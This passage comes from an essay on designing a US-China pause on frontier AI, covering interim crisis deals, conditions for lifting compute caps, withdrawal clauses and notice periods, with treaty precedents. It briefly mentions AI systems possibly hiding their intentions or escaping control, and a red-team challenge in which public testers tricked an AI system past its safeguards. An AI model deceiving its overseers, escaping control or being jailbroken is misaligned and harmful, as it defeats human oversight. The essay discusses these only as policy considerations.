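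History gives them some support. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* argues that shocking events, more than years of debate, have driven turning points in the control of new technologies. McGuire notes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive before the Cuban Missile Crisis, then agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban within nine months of it.

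The two sides had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the United States and Britain had proposed a draft of a partial ban in August 1962, two months before the Cuban Missile Crisis. The talks had looked like a failure, but they had produced a text that leaders could sign once the crisis had frightened them. This is why the final negotiations in Moscow could take less than two weeks.

A second version of the emergency view is modeled on the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days and involved about 15 American decision-makers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate and two more to take effect. On this view, a president who suddenly feared losing control of AI would not wait that long. He would seek a crude interim deal and check it with whatever was available, such as satellites, spies, inspectors and export records, while better methods were developed.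 By this account, fewer than 100 people work full-time on verifying limits on AI, and a crisis might multiply that number by a hundred or a thousand. Supporters of this view therefore think people should concentrate now on what negotiators would need in the first days, and leave elaborate hardware for later.

The advice about the first days is sensible, but the advice about hardware is riskier. Money and staff cannot shorten every delay, because engineers still have to design, manufacture and test the equipment. If that takes two years and the programme begins only after the disaster, the interim deal will be in force without the equipment for two years. The Harris brothers' fear that nobody could confirm a Chinese halt is a reason to start earlier.

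An emergency deal would also reverse the order in the staged plans, since both countries would stop first and build the inspection system afterwards. Both would be exposed on the first day, but the United States would give up a lead on the basis of satellite pictures. With such crude tools, both countries might have to shut down entire data centres. Because this first step would be large and expensive, it would be quite a good signal of intent if a disaster had made each government want the other to stop.

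It is less clear that a disaster would make them want that. In 1962 both leaders knew whose missiles were in Cuba, but after an AI-caused blackout, investigators might need weeks to establish which system was responsible, and Washington might suspect a Chinese attack. The shocks so far have had modest effects. The Los Angeles Times reported in May that alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model had helped revive talks between the two governments. In September, however, senior American officials still doubted that they could enforce or verify any agreement, according to the newspaper's *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). The article also describes a warning from China's spy chief that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. A US official thought this reflected private thinking in Xi's government, so Beijing might be more willing to agree after a worse shock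 than its public statements suggest.

Even a rushed deal would need later stages. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes how Plan A begins with a hurried stopgap, which the two countries then build into a more robust system. As the North Korean freeze shows, the parties to a stopgap may keep putting off the difficult steps while the equipment stays where it is. An interim AI deal could reduce that danger by lasting only 90 days at a time and listing what each government must do before each renewal. The first period might require both to declare their large data centres, the second to admit inspectors, and the third to agree on a limit low enough to matter. Officials could draft that list before any disaster, as they did with the test ban.

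## Relaxing, ending or leaving a pause

Under an interim deal that lapses after 90 days, each government knows how long it is committed. A longer pause needs terms for raising the limits, ending them, and letting one party leave early. Governments will examine those terms closely before they sign.

Governments will stay out of a pause that is too hard to leave, but if leaving is too easy, a promise to pause is worth little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government expects to gain 2 points a year from a pause for five years, while safety research catches up, and to lose 1 point a year after that in growth and medicines. A five-year pause is then worth 10 points. If the pause lasts 20 years because nobody can agree to end it, the government loses 15 points in the later years and ends up at −5, so it would refuse to sign. A right to leave on a year's notice raises the value to 9, if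 the government gives notice at the end of year five. But its rival has the same right and might use it in the second year.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how earlier treaties on weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer provide for ending or leaving them. Some have an end date and others run indefinitely, but none sets criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. Most of the detail concerns members that want to leave before the goal is reached. A ban on biological weapons doesn't need criteria for ending because it is meant to be permanent. Most supporters of a pause, however, want frontier development to resume once it is safe, so negotiators have little precedent to follow.

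The Iran deal, which Finke did not survey, comes a little closer. Some of the remaining sanctions were due to end after eight years, or sooner if international inspectors concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The inspectors never reached that conclusion, but a pause could combine a technical finding with a date in the same way.

### Conditions for raising the limit

Finke assumes an agreement that caps the computation used to train a model. The cap rises when a relaxation condition is met. The cap would probably rise in several steps, and a high enough cap amounts to ending the pause.

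Finke proposes four tests for such a condition. It should be accurate, meaning that it holds only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper and opponents of AI try to block it. The parties should be able to verify whether it holds. It should preserve enough sovereignty that a government that changes its mind has a plausible way out. And it helps if earlier treaties have used something similar successfully. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and grades the candidates as follows:

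| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no end date) | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Progress in preparedness, including expert agreement that the risk has fallen | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
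| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Conditions written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A pause with no end date does fairly well on accuracy because it ends only when every party consents, and they would probably consent only if the danger had fallen. But it could also continue long after that. It does badly on sovereignty because of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under that convention, members generally can't leave a treaty that says nothing about leaving, unless they meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A member can plead a fundamental change that nobody foresaw, and Finke thinks an outsider about to overtake the members might qualify. (Finke's text calls the precedent for this option low, although the table grades it medium.)

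A fixed term is the easiest condition for ending a pause to verify, but the least accurate, because the end date doesn't depend on whether AI is safe. Developers who expect the pause to end would also spend the last year preparing to train, and everyone with a stake in the outcome would know when to lobby.

Expert agreement is the only candidate with a high grade for accuracy. The parties could appoint a council and ask it, for example, whether lifting the limits would substantially raise the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years. But a government would resent being bound by the council's answer if it cared more about unemployment than the council does, or were willing to take more risk.

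The council could instead judge narrower technical problems, which are easier to check but may miss the danger. Finke describes a test in which people were paid to trick an AI system into giving harmful answers. In about 3,000 hours, nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a version of the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If the treaty had relied on the closed test, the cap might have risen a week before anyone learned that the safeguard did not work.

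Using incident counts to decide when to lift a pause has a different weakness, because anyone who wants to keep the pause can cause an incident. A few years without incidents involving today's models would also be weak evidence that stronger models are safe.

Who can meet the condition also matters. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed halting new American data centres until national safeguards were in place. Zvi objected in *AI #161 Part 2* that companies could not meet this condition, since only Congress can pass the safeguards, and that the bill amounted to a ban given the Congress of the time. Making a global AI project the condition creates the same problem on a larger scale. If the treaty requires a particular country's participation, that country can prolong the pause by staying out.

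### What happens if the parties disagree

Finke proposes postponing the choice. The cap would apply for five years while a new organisation wrote the conditions for relaxing it, which would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

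Finke's proposal is based on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members mainly to research. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves much faster than ozone loss, Finke puts the limits first and uses the research to determine how to lift them. *Pause For Thought* describes an earlier and simpler version, in which the pause lasts only until a regulator for frontier models is running. It is easy to check whether such a regulator exists, but harder to check whether it works well.

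Negotiators should be able to write better conditions after five years of evidence than they could today. The deadline is the weak point, because extending the pause also requires agreement. If the parties agree on nothing, the pause presumably ends. That favours whichever government is more willing to race, since it can reject every proposed condition and wait for the deadline.

Scher and colleagues choose the opposite default. Their agreement has unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years, and any amendment needs a consensus of the executive council. The limits therefore stay if either the United States or China thinks the danger has not passed. A country that the limits would keep in second place has good reason to fear this.

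*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that a temporary pause would tend to be extended. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is not hiding its intentions, and according to the essay, a standard of proof is unlikely to be met within decades. Temporary measures sometimes become permanent. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany shut its seven oldest nuclear reactors for what was meant to be three months. None of them reopened, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. A treaty could reduce this risk by requiring a stated level of confidence instead of proof, though the parties would have to agree on the level.

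The same essay warns that ending a pause could bring a sudden jump in capability. If computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, it would grow about a thousandfold over a five-year pause (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If the cap were lifted in one day, developers could use all of the added computing power at once. If the cap instead rose tenfold every six months, the same increase would take three steps, and evaluators could test the new models after each one.

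Small steps would also make a deadlock less damaging. Under the treaty, the cap could rise by one modest step if the parties can't agree, then stay there until the next review. A government that wanted to race would gain little by blocking an agreement, and one that wanted to stay paused could not freeze the cap forever. Cautious governments would dislike any automatic increase, but if they insist on having none, they may end up with a worse default.

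### How North Korea and the United States left

Many arms control treaties let a member leave if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests.

North Korea first gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, during a dispute with inspectors over its past plutonium production. It suspended the notice that June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003, weeks after expelling the inspectors, it announced that it would be out the next day, since it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. The treaty requires three months. (Finke's survey gives six, but Article X says three.)

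North Korea blamed its withdrawal on hostile American policy and a resolution by the inspectors' governing board. Many members still do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. The dispute has made little practical difference, since North Korea kept what it needed to build weapons. The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for acting against a state that has left, though they admit that the sanctions did not stop the programme.

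The United States followed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's rules for withdrawal when it left. The treaty had limited defences against long-range missiles since 1972, so that the United States and the Soviet Union would each remain vulnerable to the other. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, arguing that the treaty kept the United States from protecting itself against terrorists and rogue states. Workers had begun clearing a site for interceptor missiles in Alaska before he gave notice, and they started building the silos two days after the notice period ended.

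Russia called the American withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. Russia had far more missiles than the planned defences could stop. It still abandoned another arms treaty, START II, the day after the withdrawal took effect. If one country left an AI pause, another could respond this calmly only if it had a comparable reserve.

Both cases suggest that if a country suspends its withdrawal notice and later revives it, the notice period should start again from zero, and that a pause treaty should say what a departing member may keep. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes furthest on the second point. It requires a country that wants to leave to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. After it left, other members could still use sabotage or force against it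 if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that these measures go beyond any withdrawal clause they readily found.

A clause requiring members to give notice and hand over their chips before leaving might work against a small country. But a superpower that wanted to leave in order to race would keep its chips and break the treaty, or cheat in secret without giving notice. The clause could also keep the United States and China from joining, because each would be promising to give up its chips if the pause ever put it at a disadvantage and it wanted to leave.

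### Is four months' notice enough?

Finke recommends a notice period of four months. This assumes that a country outside the agreement has bought enough chips to train at the level of the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. A member that sees this needs to be free of the agreement before the outsider can start training. The fastest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months, but Finke uses the fastest time in which anyone has completed a frontier data centre so far, which is about four months.

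The calculation assumes that the member notices at once. Suppose it takes the United States two months to discover the construction and give notice:

| Notice period | The outsider builds in 4 months | The outsider builds in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | The US is free 2 months after the outsider is ready | The US is free 6 months before the outsider is ready |
| 12 months | The US is free 10 months after the outsider is ready | The US is free 2 months after the outsider is ready |

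A country with better methods and a working laboratory could tolerate two months, but might not tolerate ten. Four months is therefore about the longest notice that a careful government facing an outsider would accept. It is also short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites.

The problem looks different when the departing member is the rival. If China gives notice on 1 January, it is barred from training above the cap until 1 May, but it can collect data, write code, run small experiments and build data centres. It could have started on all of this before giving notice. A builder as fast as the record holder could complete a new site within the notice period and begin training there on 1 May.

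Four months would probably be enough if the United States still had its chips in place and its laboratories could restart in a month or two. It would not be enough if the United States had to build new data centres that each took 12 months, because China could then use its new sites for up to eight months longer. Under the hardwired pause, four months would hardly matter, because both countries would first have to make new training chips.

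The notice period therefore has to be shorter than the time an outsider needs to catch up and longer than the time the slowest member needs to restart. A four-month period works only if every member can restart within that time, and keeping laboratories that ready has its own dangers. The catch-up time also shrinks as computing power grows, so a notice period that is short enough in the first year may be too long by the third.

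A few additions would help:

- **When one member's notice runs out, the others should be free on the same day.** Otherwise, if the United States answered a Chinese notice of 1 January with its own on 1 February, it would have to stay paused until 1 June, a month longer than China. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 worked this way. Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone in December 1936.
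- **Inspections should continue until the last day**, and the departing member should not add chips in the meantime. Japan's naval architects spent their two years designing the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice the size the treaty allowed.
- **The notice could depend on the reason for leaving.** Four months would apply if a joint body confirmed that an outsider was about to pass the cap, and 12 months in all other cases. The members might also respond to an outsider by raising the cap together, so that nobody had to leave.

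A much longer notice period would give the remaining members more protection on paper, but it would make leaving openly less attractive than cheating in secret. It also would not force a determined government to keep complying. Under the Paris climate agreement, members could give notice only after three years and then had to wait another year. President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, and the withdrawal took effect only in November 2020, but his administration spent those years undoing the policies meant to meet the American target. A government that stopped complying with an AI pause could do far more damage in three years than one that stopped complying with the Paris agreement.

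Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. This seems optimistic, since the United States and China could still leave in practice. A withdrawal clause would at least give them a reason to announce their departure.

### Dean Ball's questions

The best-known challenge to supporters of a pause on these points came from Dean Ball in the spring of 2026. He had been the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, as Mounk notes in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, and he is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*. *A bilateral AI pause?* reprints his questions:

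1. What exactly would have to be achieved before the pause ended, who would decide whether it had been, and what if one country thought so and the other did not?
2. Would the United States need capital controls to stop its investors from funding chip factories, data centres or laboratories in third countries?
3. Would it have to revoke the passports of AI researchers and chip engineers?
4. What should we make of the fact that such controls are typical of autocracies?
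5. Does all this mean that the agreement has to be global?

David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft by Scher and colleagues, replied in detail, as did Maxime Fournes of the campaign group PauseAI. Zvi records both replies in *AI #162*, where he writes that he does not want a pause now but thinks people should work out the answers before anyone needs them. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten also conceded in *Open Thread 427* that people were asking good questions about the details.

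Nobody has fully answered the first question. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China decide by consensus, and that the limits stay in place if they disagree. Finke says who would write the criteria. Neither offers a measurement that both governments would accept as showing that it is safe to resume, and Finke expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts today would find no clear majority for any answer. A government that signed now would be agreeing to a procedure without knowing what standard had to be met before development could resume.

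Capital is not much use without chips. If the United States and China both control exports of chips and chipmaking tools, an American investor can pay for a data center in a third country but can't get the chips to fill it. Narrow limits on investment would probably cover most of the remaining cases. The US Treasury has had such limits since January 2025, banning some American investments in Chinese AI and chip companies and requiring investors to report others. Small laboratories that look for better algorithms need few chips, so they would be the main gap.

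People are harder to control than chips. *We're Not Ready* warned that if only some countries paused, many researchers would go elsewhere to keep building larger models. But a country can forbid its citizens from doing this work abroad without forbidding travel. Since 2022, American export rules have restricted what US citizens, wherever they live, can do to help make advanced chips in China. The draft by Scher and colleagues makes each government responsible for its part of a project, even if a company in one country employs someone in a second who operates chips in a third.

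Governments could also pay people to stay. In 1994 the United States, Russia and others set up the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Paying all 5,000 a million dollars a year to work on safety or medicine would cost $5 billion a year, a lot for a research programme but far less than the companies spend on data centres. Some would still leave because they preferred their old work or received a larger offer.

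China already restricts travel, even without a pause. Zvi reports that in March 2026 it barred two founders of Manus, a Singapore-based AI company, from leaving the country while it reviewed Meta's $2 billion purchase of the firm. Ball thought this would hurt China because founders would learn to move abroad before starting a company. Similarly, if researchers expected to lose their passports in a pause, those who most wanted to continue their work would leave while governments were still negotiating.

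Ball's fourth question has no comfortable answer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement creates some authoritarian risks, but they think the present course is worse. Under the agreement, governments would track where researchers work, in addition to using interviews and auditors. Zvi complains that critics often pick the harshest way of enforcing a pause and then accuse its supporters of wanting that. The complaint is fair about passports but less fair about research restrictions, which supporters have proposed themselves.

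Scher and colleagues answer yes to the fifth question. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US-Chinese pause without worldwide enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer did. They think the two countries could get almost every other country to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure or, if necessary, by imposing sanctions. Two years is less than half of Finke's five-year term, so other countries would have to have joined the agreement, or be unable to get chips, well before the first relaxation conditions were due. The less reliably the two governments controlled chips, the more they would have to control researchers and investors, and the stronger Ball's objection would be.
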